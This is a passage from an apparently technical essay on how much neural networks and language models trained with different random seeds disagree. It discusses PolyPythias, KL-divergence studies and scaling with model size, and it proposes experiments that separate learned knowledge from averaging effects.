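On these tasks, a single wide network did better than an ensemble of narrow ones, so averaging alone cannot explain the benefit of width. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023) reports the same for six-layer image networks on CIFAR-10. The larger networks disagreed less and also had less of the error that averaging cannot remove. Disagreement does not measure this remaining error, and the results of Geiger and colleagues show that disagreement can shrink even when the remaining error does not.

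### Language models

Few groups can afford to pretrain a large language model several times. According to *PolyPythias*, one group trained ten 7-billion-parameter models but did not release the checkpoints. The fifty *PolyPythias* runs are public, but the largest models have only 410 million parameters. Each seed sets both the initial weights and the composition of the batches, so these runs cannot separate the two effects.

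Two *PolyPythias* runs of the same size often answer differently despite having similar accuracy. Their agreement on multiple-choice questions is measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. At the end of training, kappa was about 0.5, which with four equally common options means the two runs gave the same answer to about 62% of questions. It had peaked at about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, when the models were only starting to do better than guessing. Models at that stage have learned little and rely heavily on how common each word is, and sharing this crude rule makes them agree often.

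Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar rise and fall in agreement, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' predictions for each token. After a brief initial phase, models with different seeds converged sharply, diverged sharply, and then, except for the smallest, slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster. Models agreed more on frequent tokens and grammatical words than on rare tokens and content words. We would expect this if disagreement reflects a shortage of data, at least when comparing words within one model size.

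Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how disagreement changes with model size in their own character-level models and in a range of published models. Disagreement fell slowly, scaling as the number of parameters raised to a power between −0.08 and −0.20, so models with ten times as many parameters would disagree 17% to 37% less. The avoidable loss fell faster, so disagreement within ensembles made up a growing share of it in larger language models. This is compatible with the falling share in EfficientNet networks, because Christensen and colleagues divide by total uncertainty, which includes noise, while Ravanbakhsh and colleagues divide by an estimate of the avoidable loss, which excludes it.

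Disagreement can disappear almost completely when models learn from another model. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) trains several small models to imitate a large one and uses their predictions to estimate its uncertainty. When only their initial weights differed, the small models hardly disagreed, which would have shown only that they had copied the same teacher. The method had to give each one a different view of the data to produce useful disagreement. Models with 1 billion parameters could then help identify false answers from a model with 8 billion.

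### An experiment to separate knowledge from averaging

Since internal averaging and better learning both reduce disagreement, a test must also measure the error that remains after averaging over seeds. A researcher could create a task with known probabilities, train 20 networks at each of several widths on the same data, and compare their disagreement with the squared error of their average. Suppose the disagreement is 0.10 and the squared error 0.05 at a small width, and the disagreement falls to 0.01 at a large width. If the squared error has also fallen to 0.005, the large networks have learned more. If it is still 0.05, the extra width has only averaged away differences between the networks. Geiger and colleagues found something close to the second result, but they measured classification errors on familiar images. The new test should include inputs far from the training data and training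 sets of several sizes, with enough training for each network to fit its data.

For language models, the researcher could add documents about invented people to the training text, giving the birthplace of half of them and omitting it for the rest. The omitted birthplaces can't be learned from the text, so if disagreement about them falls as models grow, the reason can't be that larger models have learned the answers. If all the large models spread their probability over many towns, their predictions correctly reflect the missing information, but the entropy formula wrongly counts the uncertainty as aleatoric. If they all confidently name the same town, the epistemic and aleatoric estimates are both low, even though the models had no information about the birthplace. Models of the size used in *PolyPythias* would be enough for a first test.
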